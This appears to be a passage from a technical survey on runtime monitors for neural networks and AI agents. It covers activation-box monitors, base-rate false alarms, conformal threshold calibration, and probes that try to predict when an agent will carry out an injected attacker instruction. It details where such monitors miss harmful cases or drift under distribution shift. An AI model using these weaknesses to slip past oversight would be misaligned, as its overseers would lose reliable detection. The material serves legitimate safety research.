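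This monitor's warnings are sound, meaning that it warns only when the pattern is outside the zone. When it does, the network may still have been right, as the results for a handwritten-digit classifier show. The last column follows from the published figures and the network's 1.19% error rate.

| Neurons allowed to differ (γ) | Images with a warning | Warnings that were real mistakes | Share of all mistakes caught |
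|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% |

With a larger zone, a higher share of the monitor's warnings flagged real mistakes, but the monitor missed most of the mistakes. Its formal guarantee is the same in both rows.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded the range of each neuron's values instead of whether it was on or off. In a small example with two neurons, the training inputs for one class gave values from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. These ranges form a box. If the network assigns a new input to this class but the second neuron's value is 0.45, the monitor rejects the answer.

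By construction, the monitor never rejects an input that was used to build the box. Henzinger and colleagues also show that if no further input from a known class could enlarge the boxes, the monitor warns only when the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. In practice, nobody can try every possible picture of a cat to check that the box for cats is complete. The method also assumes that late layers respond similarly to inputs of the same class and differently to inputs of different classes. When they don't, the monitor can accept an unfamiliar object because it falls inside a box.

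Small changes in lighting can push a familiar scene just outside a monitor's box of neuron values. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, calculated how far these values could move if each number in a training input changed by up to Δ, and enlarged the box to cover them. A warning then proves that no training input lies within Δ of the new one. On a laboratory race track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected new conditions such as darkness or ice at about the same rate. The proof limits false alarms near the training data but does not establish how many dangerous situations the monitor misses.

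Researchers disagree about how closely these tools are related to runtime verification. Cheng and colleagues said one could understand the comfort zone as a safety property, which would make their monitor related to traditional runtime monitors. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) says that such monitors "fundamentally differ" from those for software and hardware. Both views are reasonable. The monitors check an exact property, but that property describes how familiar an activation is, while a traditional specification describes what the system should do.

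### What error rates mean in service

A detector that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A probe that catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 950 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
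|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Alarm | 950 | 99,990 |
| No alarm | 50 | 9,899,010 |

Of the 100,940 alarms, only 950 (0.94%) are correct. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person almost 1,700 hours. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct, so a good result on balanced data is a poor guide to the review workload in deployment.

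Half of the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in 10,500. Adding a second detector can help, as in the cascades that Google and Anthropic use. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, both flag about 903 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, so 47% of the final alarms are correct. The improvement is smaller if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

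A correct formal monitor doesn't have this problem, because when it returns false, the recorded run violates the property, however rare violations are. But an overly broad rule causes the same practical problem, as it did in 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a detector may score many steps in one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. Over twenty steps, the chance is 64%. A developer who reports only the rate per step may greatly understate how often the system interrupts harmless work.

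### Guarantees for a threshold

Conformal calibration gives a detector a statistical guarantee on false alarms. The developer first fixes the detector, then uses it to score n examples known to be harmless. A new input x with score s(x) gets the value

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

With 99 harmless examples, an input that outscores all of them has p = 1/100. If a new harmless input comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of ranking first is at most 1%. A system that raises an alarm when p is at most 0.01 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

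This argument requires the old and new harmless examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. The 1% rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested conformal calibration on language models that rated emails as legitimate or suspicious. These detectors read text, but the calibration works for any fixed score, including a probe's. With Claude Sonnet 4, an ordinary threshold chosen to give at most 1% false alarms gave 4.0%. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of unwanted emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, which left few possible thresholds.

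The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm would meet it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which uses probes to predict when robots will fail, describes a procedure that also limits missed failures. The procedure searches for a threshold that meets both limits and selects none if no such threshold exists. This requires labelled examples of failure, which are easier to collect for robots in a laboratory than for rare attacks or hidden intentions.

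To handle runs with many steps, the same study calibrates its own probe on the highest score from each successful run. A new successful run then has at most the chosen probability of setting off any alarm, whether or not its steps are independent.

Gao uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with 95% confidence for the particular threshold the developer obtains. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. With the threshold set at the highest of their scores, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of the 59 scores falls in the top 5% of all harmless scores, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A limit of 1% needs 299 cases, and a limit of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases. One of Gao's experiments, with a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent harmless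 cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit.

These guarantees weaken when the harmless inputs change. Bista and colleagues show that if the new distribution differs from the old one by at most ε (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event), the limit on the false alarm rate rises from α to α + ε. With α at 1% and ε at 3%, the developer can guarantee only that the rate is at most 4%. More generally, learned detectors can fail when inputs or models adapt to them.

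Gao's experiment on AgentDojo shows that detectors can fail even without such adaptation. The probes had to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Two other detectors that used activations had thresholds set for 10% false alarms, but their false-alarm rates on new tasks were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the smaller one less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks probably differed from those used for calibration. In two of Gao's other settings, adding activations to a text-based detector improved detection at low false-alarm rates, but the best detectors still missed about 22% to 36% of the positive cases.
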